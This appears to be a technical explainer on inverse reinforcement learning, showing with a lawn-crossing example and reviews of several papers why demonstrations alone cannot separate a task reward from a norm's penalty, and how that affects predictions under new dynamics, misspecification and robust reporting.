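More messages from the same friend in the same chat wouldn't help, but messages to people outside the group might, if the friend is just as fond of them and the custom doesn't apply there. Records of how the group reacts to open sympathy would also help, but a demonstration dataset doesn't include them.

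### A walker who dislikes grass anyway

An analyst who reads the sign correctly can still credit it with behaviour it didn't cause. Suppose a walker has never noticed the sign but dislikes grass, and so crosses the lawn 20% of the time and the yard 73%. Comparing the two rates gives a penalty of 2.39, as before, and the sign makes that answer look convincing. But if the park took the sign down, the walker would still cross the lawn 20% of the time.

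More walks at the lawn and the yard would only make the analyst surer of the wrong penalty. The analyst needs to see the walker choose whether to cross grass when no norm applies. At a lawn with no sign, where the shortcut saves the same time, the walker will also cross 20% of the time, which shows the analyst that the avoidance comes from taste.

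## When does a wrong separation lead to wrong predictions?

An analyst who mistakenly attributes the effect of the walker's dislike of grass to the sign will still predict crossings correctly while the sign is up, because the wrong split and the right one have the same total reward. Once the park removes the sign, the analyst's predictions will be wrong. Several other changes would not make the two splits' predictions differ.

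### Known and unknown amounts

Consider again the three walkers who each cross the lawn 20% of the time. They would behave differently if the norm ended, but not after every change:

| Change | d = 0, k = 1.386 | d = 1, k = 2.386 | d = −1.386, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Rain makes the shortcut worth 1 more | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| A new fine costs 1 on top of the existing norm | 8% | 8% | 8% |
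| The existing penalty doubles | 6% | 2% | 20% |
| A robot that gains 2 from the shortcut follows the same norm | 65% | 40% | 88% |

For the rain and the new fine, the analyst only has to change d − k by a known amount. For the last two changes, the analyst needs k itself. Predicting the effect of a stricter norm therefore requires the split if the penalty doubles, but not if it rises by a known amount. Likewise, an analyst who knew that the robot gained 1 more than the walker could add 1 to −1.386 without needing the split.

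In sequential problems, shaping matters as well. "Up to shaping" below means that it doesn't matter which of the equivalent rewards the analyst has found:

| What changes | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or a reward or penalty changes by a known amount | Total reward, up to shaping |
| An action becomes impossible | Total reward, up to shaping |
| The norm ends, or its penalty is multiplied | Split, up to shaping |
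| The norm applies to a new task with a known reward | Split, up to shaping |
| The dynamics change, with the same norm and task | Total reward, with shaping resolved |
| The dynamics change, and the norm ends or moves to a new task | Split, with shaping resolved |

### Predictions that need no normalisation

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which predictions do not depend on the reward the analyst assigns to the anchor action.

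Let R_a be the column of total rewards for action a, with one entry per state, and P_a the transition matrix for that action. If J is the anchor action, then

R_a = A_a R_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

The analyst can compute A_a from the dynamics and b_a from the choice probabilities, but R_J is free. Suppose a change turns each R_a into H_a R_a + g_a, where the matrix H_a and the amounts g_a are known. The analyst can predict the new behaviour without knowing R_J if and only if

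H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J for every action a

where Ã_a is A_a recomputed for the new dynamics. The amounts g_a don't appear. If the change only adds known amounts, every H_a is the identity matrix and Ã_a = A_a, so the condition holds. If only the dynamics change, the condition requires Ã_a = A_a, which new dynamics rarely satisfy.

With the actions and dynamics fixed, only three kinds of linear change pass this test under every transition law. The analyst can add known amounts, multiply all rewards by the same number, or add one common amount everywhere, even an unknown one. Multiplying the reward of a single action fails the test. In Rust's bus study, for instance, the choices alone don't determine how a 10% rise in replacement costs would affect behaviour, but they do determine the effect of a rise of known size, measured in units of the manager's reward.

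The analyst can also predict what happens when an action disappears, provided the remaining actions and states stay the same. Shaping cancels among the remaining actions as before. For example, the walker takes the path 80% of the time, the gate 15% and the fence 5%. If the park locks the gate, the shares become 94% for the path and 6% for the fence.

The effect of lifting an outright ban is harder to predict because doing so adds an action that the demonstrator never took. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the analyst can predict the use of this new action only if its reward and transitions are suitable combinations of the rewards and transitions of existing actions. Entering a walled garden that nobody could enter before will seldom meet that condition.

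Predicting how much better or worse off a change will leave the demonstrator can take more information than predicting behaviour. A wrong separation still predicts both correctly when the change is additive and known. In the lawn example, the new fine lowers the expected value of the choice by about 0.14 for each of the three walkers, but ending the norm would raise it by 0.47, 1.09 or nothing, depending on the split.

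Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a firm that decides whether to operate in a market. Its fixed running cost, its entry cost and the scrap value it receives on leaving can't all be determined from its choices. An analyst can set either the running cost or the scrap value to zero and fit those choices perfectly, but the model can then mispredict the effect of a subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost. Setting the running cost to zero makes the estimated entry cost and scrap value too high, so the model overestimates the subsidy and exaggerates how often firms enter and leave. Setting the scrap value to zero makes the estimated entry cost too low or even negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

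They found a similar problem in real data on American farmland. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching land between uses to zero. They rejected those values using land resale prices as extra evidence. The old and new models still predicted the same change in land use after a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted changes in opposite directions after a rise in the cost of replanting crops, which a fertiliser tax might cause.

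Correct assumptions about the form of the reward can allow more predictions without determining every reward. Suppose the way a firm's profits depend on demand is known except for some weights, and the firm cannot influence demand. If demand varies enough, the analyst can infer the weights from the firm's choices and then predict how the firm would respond to more volatile demand, even though its entry cost remains unknown.

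### What new dynamics expose

Shaping behaves like a refundable deposit only while the dynamics stay the same. Suppose the analyst has recovered a reward that includes the shaping term η(s) − γE[η(s′)|s,a], calculated under the old dynamics. Under the new dynamics, the reward for action a contains an error of

γ (E_new[η(s′)|s,a] − E_old[η(s′)|s,a])

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let η be 10 in a park and 0 elsewhere. A street led to the park 90% of the time before a flood, but leads there 80% of the time after it. The analyst's reward for taking the street is then 0.9 too low. If the walker faces this choice once and actually takes the street 50% of the time after the flood, the analyst predicts 29%.

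Even a tiny change in the dynamics can produce a large prediction error, because the data place no limit on η.

Theorem 4.12 in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) covers a demonstrator who maximises an unknown task reward subject to limits with known costs. The analyst wants every reward that fits the demonstrations to give the same behaviour in new settings, including all transition laws in some neighbourhood of the original one and all thresholds for the limits. This is guaranteed if and only if every reward that fits equals the true task reward plus a constant.

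For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the theorem assumes that some policy stays strictly within the original limits and that the true reward belongs to the class the analyst considers.

A separation that is wrong only by a constant still predicts correctly, because adding a constant never changes behaviour. It has been shown that any neighbourhood of transition laws, however small, contains two that together expose every other error. The thresholds matter because some are so high that the limits no longer bind, so the recovered reward cannot contain any of the limits' costs.

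If the reward can take any form and there is more than one state, the guarantee always fails, because shaping can change the reward by more than a constant without changing the demonstrated behaviour. A wrong reward may still predict behaviour correctly in a particular new environment, but the analyst has to check each such environment separately.

The theorem assumes the limits' costs are known, so an analyst who must also infer the penalty needs at least as much information to predict behaviour both with and without the norm.

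### Folding the penalty into the reward

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning learns a cost function c for a known task reward r. The algorithm usually has three nested parts, which train a policy, adjust a multiplier λ until the policy respects the constraint, and adjust c until the policy resembles the demonstrator's.

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that the multiplier can be unnecessary. The policy depends only on r − λc, so if the analyst's class of cost functions includes every non-negative multiple of each member, the algorithm can set λ to 1 and learn the product λc directly. It can then use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find a correction to the known reward, an approach called inverse reward correction.

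The tests used five simulated robots: Ant, Half-Cheetah, Walker, Swimmer and Inverted Pendulum. Most of the hidden constraints limited the robot's horizontal position. The main comparison method, MECL, learns an explicit constraint with a multiplier. Another, GACL, is an older adversarial imitation method. Each method was trained five times on each robot, and the simplified methods ran for 5 million steps each time.

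Hugessen and colleagues measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with a violation, and compared methods on each measure using four summary statistics across the robots. Their full method did significantly better than MECL on all four statistics for reward and on three for violations. It discouraged penalties on the demonstrator's own behaviour, estimated future reward and future penalty separately, and periodically reset part of its networks. A basic version without these additions also had significantly fewer violations than MECL on three statistics, but its advantage in reward was less clear.

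On three of the five robots, at least one simplified version earned clearly more reward than MECL with a similar violation rate. On the other two, the ranges overlapped for both reward and violation rate. Another experiment used Half-Cheetah demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the constraint. The full method and MECL both kept violations near zero, and the full method earned significantly more reward only at 20%.

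The simplified methods also used a different algorithm to train the policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the multiplier. When Hugessen and colleagues combined that algorithm with an explicit multiplier, the combination performed poorly. They conclude that reward correction can compete with explicit constraints, but not that it is always better.

These tests used the same task, constraint and dynamics for learning and evaluation. Under those conditions, any total reward that fits the demonstrations should work well, so the theory predicts good performance. The results are useful evidence that the simpler training works, but the tests don't measure transfer.

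### Carrying a correction to a new task

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on training and transfer. It first derives upper bounds on the number of samples needed to estimate all the corrections, or all the cost functions, that fit the demonstrator's behaviour. The bound for explicit constraints has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9. This factor comes from estimating which actions would earn more than the demonstrator's and must therefore be forbidden.

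The bounds also contain different constants, and neither has a matching lower bound. They therefore don't prove that explicit constraints need 100 times as many samples, although reward correction did learn faster in the experiments.

To transfer the norm to a new task, Yue and colleagues add the learned correction unchanged to the new task reward. In their worked example, an agent with discount factor γ = 0.7 walks towards a goal with a reward of 10, and the norm bans a cell on the direct route. The direct route has a value of 4.9 at the point where the routes divide, and the detour has a value of 2.4. A correction of −3 on the banned cell lowers the direct route's value to 1.9, so the agent takes the detour, as the demonstrator does.

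If the goal's reward doubles, the direct route is worth 6.8 even with the correction, and the detour only 4.8. The agent now walks through the banned cell. (Yue and colleagues also make some moves random, which lowers the detour's value to 4.0.)

The demonstrator never enters that cell, so the demonstrations give only a lower limit of 2.5 on its penalty. A penalty of 3 fits the demonstrations but is too small for the new task, where the goal's reward is doubled and a penalty above 5 would have kept the agent out.

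Yue and colleagues prove that a learned cost function avoids this problem if the norm is an outright ban. The function keeps the agent away from any action that would earn more than the demonstrator's choices in both the old and new settings, since the norm must forbid such an action in both. But an analyst could get the same safety by forbidding everything outside the demonstrated route, which would make the agent worse at the task. A further theorem therefore gives conditions for nearly optimal behaviour. The true norm must stay the same, the learned cost must work well with the new reward under the old dynamics, and the new dynamics must be similar enough to the old ones.

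The tests of both methods used four grids of 7 by 7 cells. Reaching the goal was worth 1 during learning and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the respective new tasks. The chance of a random move rose from 5% during learning to 10% in the new tasks. There, the learned corrections led to violations. With explicit costs, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's.

The results were similar for a Half-Cheetah that had to stay out of a blocked region. When rewards were 10% higher and the robot's observations were noisy, the correction failed to prevent violations, and the explicit cost transferred better. This test used only three runs per method.

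Explicit costs are less reliable when the norm sets a limit above zero. On one grid with such a limit, reward correction stayed safe when the goal's reward rose from 1 to 1.4 but not when it reached 1.6, while the explicit cost stayed safe up to 2, the highest value tested. But a change in dynamics can make the explicit cost fail too. Suppose entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8, ignoring discounting. A learned cost of 0.85 would also explain why the demonstrator stays out. If a certain move now reaches the cell only 90% of the time, the learned cost puts the move's expected cost at 0.765, which is within the limit. The true expected cost is 0.9, so the move breaks the norm.

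### A ban or a price

Safety is the right test if the norm is a ban. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* points out more generally that bans and penalties imply different assumptions about new settings. In its example, a shorter path earns 10 and a longer one 9, but the demonstrator takes the longer one. Either a ban on a state along the shorter path or a penalty of 1.5 for entering that state would explain this choice. If the longer path's reward falls to 8, an agent that respects the ban still takes it, but an agent with the penalty takes the shorter path, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty.

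The demonstrations don't show whether the agent treats the norm as a penalty or a ban. Someone who keeps off the grass on ordinary days may cross it when they are about to miss a train. If they weigh the norm against other goals, only the penalty model predicts this correctly. An analyst has to know which kind of norm it is before treating a crossing in the new task as a failure of the method.

Hugessen and colleagues also propose a kind of transfer that Yue and colleagues didn't test, which uses the learned correction as the cost in a new constraint, with a new multiplier for the new task. In the example with the banned cell, multiplying the penalty of 3 by slightly more than 1.67 would keep the agent out after the goal's reward doubled. The failures that Yue and colleagues report therefore don't refute this proposal, which Hugessen and colleagues didn't test either. The survey points out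 that finding the right multiplier means solving the constrained problem again, so the method may lose some of its simplicity. New dynamics could still expose any shaping in the correction.

Both methods take the task reward as given, so neither shows how to separate it from the penalty using demonstrations alone. Suppose the shortcut over the lawn is worth 1 to the walker, but the analyst assumes it is worth nothing. Reward correction then gives a penalty of 1.386 instead of the true 2.386, yet still fits the walker's behaviour perfectly. For a robot that gains 2 from the shortcut, the analyst predicts crossings 65% of the time instead of the correct 40%. If the analyst instead assumes the shortcut is worth −1.386 to the walker, the assumed reward fully explains the behaviour. The demonstrations then give no evidence of a norm under either method, and the analyst expects the robot to cross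 88% of the time.

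## Can the demonstrations themselves show that an assumption is false?

An analyst who assumed the wrong value for the shortcut still fitted the walker's behaviour perfectly, because some penalty always accounted for the difference. In general, an assumption that leaves as many unknowns as there are independent numbers in the data will fit almost any behaviour. If it leaves fewer, the model is what economists call over-identified, which means those numbers must satisfy at least one equation, and the demonstrations can show that they don't.

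### Counting spare equations

The lawn and the yard leave no equation spare, so only a negative penalty could reveal a mistake there.

Demonstrations can more easily contradict the assumption that the total reward depends only on the state. On the 36-cell grid, if all the states are linked, the 108 independent log-odds must follow from 35 differences in value between states, which leaves 73 spare equations to test the assumption. If no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest using least squares to find the reward that depends on the action as little as possible. The dependence that remains could be the norm an analyst is looking for, because a penalty on climbing or running depends on the action.

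However, passing all 73 checks gives no information about how the total reward divides into task reward and penalty, because a dislike of grass and a norm against standing on it both produce a total reward that depends only on the state.

A preference for the sparsest or simplest explanation only ranks the explanations that fit, so it adds no equations that the demonstrations could violate. The analyst can make sparsity testable by stating it as a limit. For example, if a norm penalises at most two of five equally valuable shortcuts, the walker must use at least three of them at the same rate and use the others no more often.

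| Assumption | What in the demonstrations could contradict it | An error that would not show |
|---|---|---|
| The task reward depends only on the state | Two unpenalised actions lead to the same place, but the walker prefers one | Effort that only the penalised actions require |
| The sanctions are known | A higher fine does not reduce crossings by the predicted amount | Glares that add the same cost wherever there is a fine |
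| Only a few things are penalised | The walker crosses a supposedly banned lawn, or avoids more shortcuts than the limit allows | A norm that covers every shortcut equally |
| The simplest explanation is right | Nothing | A real norm that takes longer to describe than an equivalent taste |
| The norm is stated in words | The walker uses equally valuable shortcuts outside the stated area at different rates | A dislike of exactly the places the norm covers |

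Several of these contradictions depend on a second assumption. For instance, if the task reward can take any form, a known schedule of fines fits every dataset, because the analyst can explain any unexpected crossing rate by changing the task reward for the shortcut.

### A third junction

Suppose the walker also passes a second lawn, where the shortcut saves twice as much time. The analyst assumes that value is proportional to time saved and that the penalty for crossing grass is fixed. The log-odds of crossing should then be

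2d − k = 2 − 2.386 = −0.386

so the walker should cross about 40% of the time. There are still only two unknowns, but now three log-odds to match.

If the walker actually crosses 20% of the time, at least one assumption is false. The analyst can repair the model in several ways, each of which fits all three junctions:

| What the analyst changes at the third junction | Worth of shortcut | Penalty | Noise scale | On the grass if the norm ends |
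|---|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty is larger | 2 | 3.39 | 1 | 88% |
| The extra time is worth nothing | 1 | 2.39 | 1 | 73% |
| The walker chooses more carefully | 2 | 2.39 | 0.28 | Nearly 100% |

A quota of one crossing in five at each lawn would produce the larger penalty, because its multiplier rises with the temptation. The demonstrations do not support any of the three repairs over the others, but the repairs lead to different predictions about what will happen when the norm ends.

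A paved shortcut that also saves twice as much time could distinguish these three explanations. Assuming no norm applies there, the walker would take it 88% of the time if only the penalty was wrong, 73% if the extra time saved is worthless, and nearly always if higher stakes make the walker more careful.

The analyst also needs enough data to detect the conflict. The observed log-odds at the third junction differ from the prediction by 1.0. With 30 walks at each junction, the margin of error on that difference is about ±1.5, so the model would appear to fit. With 100 walks it is about ±0.8, which is small enough to detect the conflict.

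If the analyst keeps the model anyway, more data won't correct it. With equal numbers of walks at the three junctions, the best-fitting values are d = 0.73 and k = 2.52. They predict crossing rates of 14% at the first lawn, 67% in the yard and 26% at the second lawn. The observed rates are 20%, 73% and 20%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, for rewards linear in known features, the squared error around the best-fitting reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, even if no reward in the class is correct. More demonstrations therefore make the estimates more precise but leave them wrong.

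### Combining assumptions

Assumptions that each fit any data on their own can contradict each other when combined. Suppose signs mark two lawns, the expected fine is €2 at one and €4 at the other, and the shortcut across each lawn saves as much time as the one through the yard. We know from the signs where the penalty applies, from the fines that it is twice as large at the second lawn, and from the yard what the shortcut is worth. The only unknowns are d and the weight w on each euro.

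The walker crosses the lawns about 33% and 15% of the time. The extra €2 lowers the log-odds by about 1.0, so w is 0.5 and the shortcut is worth 0.3. The walker should then take the shortcut through the yard 57% of the time, but takes it 73% of the time, which implies that d is 1. Something other than the fine, perhaps disapproving looks or mud, must lower the log-odds by 0.7 at both lawns. An analyst with data from only the two lawns would not have known that anything was missing.

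Two sources can also agree because they share an error. If an unnoticed norm with a penalty of 0.5 applies in two yards instead of one, each yard gives an estimate of 1 for d. The second yard seems to confirm the first, but d is really 1.5.

The lawn that saves twice as much time would reveal this error. The true penalty on grass is now 2.89, so the walker crosses that lawn 53% of the time instead of the predicted 40%. This lawn is a better check than another yard because doubling the time saved doubles d but not the penalty.

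The analyst could not use the same lawn to detect a walker who follows no norm but whose dislike of grass lowers the reward for crossing by 2.39. This walker crosses it 40% of the time, as the analyst predicts, but the test confirms only that crossing grass lowers the reward by a fixed amount.

### How much damage small errors do

No real demonstrator matches a model exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which departures from each standard model of behaviour an analyst can tolerate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how large the resulting errors can be.

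They call an assumed model ε-robust to a different true model if, among other conditions, every reward the analyst could infer is within distance ε of the true reward. Their distance ignores shaping and the overall scale of the reward. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if, apart from shaping and scale, they are exact opposites.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the analyst allows a wide enough range of rewards, no continuous model of choice can guarantee a distance below 1, the worst possible value on this measure, however small the error in the observed policy. This result applies to soft-optimal choice, which is continuous.

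The walker example shows why this can happen. Someone who crosses 50.5% of the time slightly prefers the grass, and one who crosses 49.5% of the time slightly prefers the path. They behave almost identically but have opposite preferences, and a distance that ignores scale treats a faint preference like a strong one.

The effect of such an error on the estimated penalty depends on how often the walker breaks the norm. Mistaking a crossing rate of 20% for 21% changes d − k by 0.06, while mistaking 0.1% for 0.2% changes it by 0.69. Penalties are therefore hardest to measure when people nearly always obey.

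Skalse and Abate also show that if the analyst's discount factor or transition law is even slightly wrong, the analyst cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. This is because a shaping term that cancels at a discount factor of 0.9 leaves behind 1% of the potential at 0.89. A potential of 100 leaves an error of 1, and the error can be larger still because behaviour does not limit the size of the potential.

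A wrong noise scale is harmless by the same measure, because it multiplies the whole reward by a constant. In the lawn example, it changes d and k by the same factor, so the analyst still predicts 73% once the norm ends. But the prediction would be wrong if the analyst subtracted a fine whose size was known independently.

These are worst cases, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could make some of the results less severe, provided the true reward remains among them. Their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced those errors.

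Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more encouraging result under stronger assumptions. The reward is linear in known features, its weights are bounded, and the analyst observes the demonstrator in several environments with known dynamics. The demonstrator acts on a slightly mistaken version of the true reward. The analyst then uses the inferred reward to choose a policy in one of those environments, and the loss is at most a constant times

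sampling error + the demonstrator's own loss from the mistake

More demonstrations reduce only the sampling error. The error has a second term, and if the analyst's noise scale is wrong, the bound on that term grows with the square of the mismatch. A wrong scale matters here because Villin and colleagues measure lost performance rather than how rewards rank policies.

Their result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, since it assumes that the analyst knows the dynamics exactly. It also doesn't let the analyst treat a typical norm as a small mistake about the task. At a one-off junction with noise scale 1, the guarantee covers a penalty of at most 0.5, and the walker's is 2.39.

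### Choosing what to report

If several splits pass every available test, the analyst can report one, report them all, or recommend a decision that works tolerably well under each.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop the last approach. They treat each piece of evidence as a restriction on the reward, and the rewards that satisfy every restriction form the feasible set F. If F is empty, the evidence or assumptions contradict each other, as at the third junction. Otherwise, the analyst chooses the answer or action x that solves

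minimise over x: the maximum over r in F of L(r, x)

where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The resulting maximum also shows how bad the choice could be.

In their example, a simulated person named Alice values the objects along a road, and the analyst must estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The analyst has one demonstration and five comparisons between trajectories or policies. These data are consistent with any difference between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which is wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the feasible set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

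In the lawn example, assuming only that d ≥ 0 means the crossing rate after the norm ends is between 50% and nearly 100%. The robust estimate is 75%, which is off by at most 25 percentage points.

The best decision also depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose reinforcing the grass before the park lifts the norm costs 30, and wear on unreinforced grass will cost 50 times the share of walks that cross it. An analyst who reports d = 0 expects wear to cost 25 and advises against reinforcement, while one who reports d = 1 expects it to cost about 37 and advises reinforcing the grass.

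The loss here is the extra cost compared with the better option. Reinforcing the grass could waste at most 5, but leaving it alone could cost up to 20 more than necessary, so the robust decision is to reinforce. If the analyst stops assuming that d ≥ 0, crossings could stay at 20% and reinforcing could also waste up to 20, so the criterion no longer favours either option.

A robust choice can also be too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that a robust choice is generally hard to compute in sequential problems, and that the worst-case loss is infinite unless the analyst limits the size of the rewards. It isn't clear what bias a particular limit introduces.

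They prefer to average over the rewards that fit the demonstrations. They show that weighting all rewards in a fixed range equally can favour some policies over others before any data arrive, so they propose weights that avoid this bias.

An average can still depend heavily on the range. If every d from 0 to 3 is equally likely, the analyst expects the walker to cross 79% of the time after the norm ends. Extending the range to 10 raises the average to 93%, although the walker's behaviour fits both ranges equally well. The robust midpoint moves only from 73% to 75%.

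| What the analyst reports | At the lawn | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A single split | d = 1 and k = 2.39, so crossings will rise to 73% | Hides the other splits that fit |
| A set of splits with bounds | Crossings will rise to between 50% and nearly 100% | May be too wide to settle a decision |
| A robust decision | Reinforce the grass | Requires the losses in advance, may be too cautious, and has to be worked out again for each decision |

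A confidence interval around a single split measures only sampling error, so it is no substitute for reporting the other splits. Van der Laan and colleagues construct valid intervals for rewards under a chosen normalisation, but these have the same limit. The interval for k from the lawn and the yard would be just as narrow if the walker disliked grass and the true penalty were zero.

Bounds can be misleadingly narrow too. Suppose the analyst knows that the penalty is at least 2 and wrongly believes that the shortcut is worth at most 0.7, when it is really worth 1. Since d = k − 1.386, the analyst concludes that d lies between 0.61 and 0.7 and that crossings will rise to between 65% and 67%, instead of the true 73%. A bigger mistake, such as believing that the shortcut was worth at most 0.5, would have been easier to catch because no split would have satisfied both beliefs.
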